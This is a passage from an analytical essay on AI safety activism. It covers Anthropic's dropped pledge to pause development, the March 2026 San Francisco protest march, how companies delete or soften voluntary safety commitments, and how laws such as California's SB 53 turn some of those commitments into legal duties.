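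Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will still delay development if it has a significant lead in building an extremely capable model, roughly one that could do the work of a large, leading research team. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race with less careful companies, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

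Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have brought much more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

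The old exception weakens Anthropic's argument about competition. It already allowed the company to keep going if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it, so Anthropic did not need to drop the pledge to keep competing. It would have had to invoke the exception, though, and Williams and Freund thought this would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own model added. That is a fair reason to redesign the policy, but a company that drops a promise before it becomes hard to keep gives people less reason to rely on the next one.

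Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In May 2025, the same month it first put its main security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. A forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The company has also kept revising the third version. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates since February, so anyone quoting the policy against the company has to check which version was in force.

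### The march that followed

The organizers of at least one protest cited the dropped pledge. On 21 March 2026, people marched from Anthropic's San Francisco office to those of OpenAI and xAI. In its invitation, Stop The AI Race (2026) complained that Anthropic had "quietly dropped its own commitment to pause". The group asked the three chief executives for the same conditional promise to pause that its July march demanded, rather than asking Anthropic to restore its earlier pledge.

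The group had already put this demand to Hassabis at a protest in September 2025, before Anthropic's decision, and it reports that he said at Davos in January that he would be open to the idea. An apparently earlier version of the invitation from Stop The AI Race (2026), with only 38 people signed up, does not mention Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic's decision therefore probably added a new grievance to a march that was already planned, as OpenAI's policy change had done for PauseAI in 2024.

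The word "quietly" was unfair, because Anthropic had announced the new policy in a blog post and given its reasons. The organisers removed the word from another notice of the march after a reader objected. But the change got little attention, coming three days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic.

*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the number at nearly 200, a figure that may come from the 189 people listed on the event page. According to Tech Newsday, none of the companies responded publicly.

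The marchers had good reason not to ask for the old pledge back, because they largely agreed with Anthropic about competition. The earlier invitation says that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action". It quotes Amodei's complaints about the "incredible market race" and reports that he said at Davos he would agree to pause with Hassabis if coordination were possible. The group was holding Anthropic to its reasoning more than to its promise. If competition is the only obstacle to a pause, Anthropic should find it easy to promise to stop when its competitors do.

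### Companies can delete the promise

A company accused of breaking a promise can delete it. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses before anyone protested about it. Google dropped its weapons pledge less than nine months after DeepMind staff cited it in a letter, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before it ever had to do so. There is no good evidence that protesters caused any of these deletions. Each promise restricted something the company wanted to do or expected to want to do.

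Protesters can answer that deleting a promise has consequences for the company, as Google found when DeepMind staff began to organise a union. This is only a partial answer, because the grievance may fade while the promise remains deleted.

Protesters can reduce the risk that a company will drop a promise by choosing promises that several companies signed together, since no company can delete those alone. They can also choose promises that are cheap to keep. A test report costs Google very little, so it has little reason to abandon reporting altogether. Keeping a pledge to turn down contracts or stop training could cost billions, and protesters have not yet saved a pledge of that kind with this method.

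### Companies can promise less

Companies may also learn to keep quiet. In *Strategic Silence* (2018), Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis found that some companies avoided publicising an environmental certification they had earned when doing so might invite charges of hypocrisy. Similarly, Williams and Freund fear that other AI developers will cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Anthropic's list of goals that are not hard commitments may be an early sign of more cautious drafting.

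However, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King found in *Keeping up Appearances* (2013) that companies facing a boycott put out more claims about their good works. AI companies also make promises to reassure governments, customers and recruits, and they still have those reasons even if protesters sometimes quote the promises back at them. But more claims are not necessarily better if they are too vague to check.

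Protesters could remove some of the reward for silence by comparing companies with a scoring system like that of Wang and colleagues, which gave no points to a company that published nothing. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that an older ranking of technology companies gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. A campaign using such a ranking could criticise Google for a late report and xAI for a missing one at the same time.

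### Compliance can make voluntary promises look adequate

PauseAI doesn't believe that voluntary commitments can make AI safe, but asking Google to honour them may suggest to some people that doing so would be enough. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A campaign that ends with the company publishing a document could strengthen that illusion.

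The best reply is that voluntary promises have already helped produce laws. Anthropic claims that frameworks like its own informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree. People who insist that companies take these frameworks seriously can also help legislators see which parts work.

This reply has a drawback for a group that wants a pause, though, because legislators copied the practice of publishing a framework and reporting on it, which companies had found tolerable, but not the pledge to pause. Laws modelled on voluntary promises may have the same limits as those promises.

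Protesters can at least argue for stronger law themselves. In September 2026, Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race did so by quoting the companies' leaders. *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* notes that Amodei and Altman had just called on governments to help control the pace of AI, and that Washington had not responded. Trazzi gave this as the reason for marching to San Francisco's City Hall. Whatever the city could do, he was not presenting voluntary promises as sufficient.

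### The small ask can hide the big one

Someone who signs a modest request about safety reports may feel used on learning that the organisers want to stop frontier development. Hiding that aim could also hurt the organisers. In Elmore's thread, Esben Kran wrote that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause. He thought people who hide their opinions on the way to power will find that nobody listens once they have it. A group that only ever mentions safety reports could be ignored in the same way.

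PauseAI mostly avoids this by stating its ultimate goal on the same page as its demands. Some press coverage has still emphasised one and neglected the other. Organisers cannot control the coverage, but they can avoid counting people who support one as supporters of the other.

Stop the AI Race has a simpler solution. It makes the conditional pause its main demand of companies, so anyone who joins knows what the group wants. But politicians who were happy to sign a letter about late reports might well refuse to sign one calling for a conditional pause.

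### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice describes how they can comply. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply with the Act.

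SB 53 would have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sets the deadline that the Seoul commitments lacked and defines deployment broadly as making a model available to others. The definition excludes releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so Google might have repeated its claim that the release was experimental, but that claim would have been no more convincing than it was before.

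The law also lets protesters send evidence of a late report to the attorney general, who has the power to act on it, instead of trying to embarrass the company into publishing. They can't sue under SB 53 themselves, so they may still need publicity if the attorney general is slow or unwilling to act. In Europe, protesters will often have less public information to use, because companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

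Companies still write their own frameworks, and SB 53 allows them to weaken these if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. Williams and Freund point out that it now covers its legal duties in a separate document and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A protester who quotes the voluntary policy may therefore be quoting something the law doesn't require Anthropic to follow, although SB 53 forbids companies from making seriously misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

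The state laws may not last. Campbell reported that the White House had released a plan for national AI legislation just before the March protest, and that President Trump wanted Congress to limit AI companies' liability. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws with a weaker one, some of these duties would become voluntary again.

None of the three laws would help people who object to military contracts. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the two state laws are about catastrophic risks. None of them would have made OpenAI's old ban on military uses or Google's weapons pledge legally binding.
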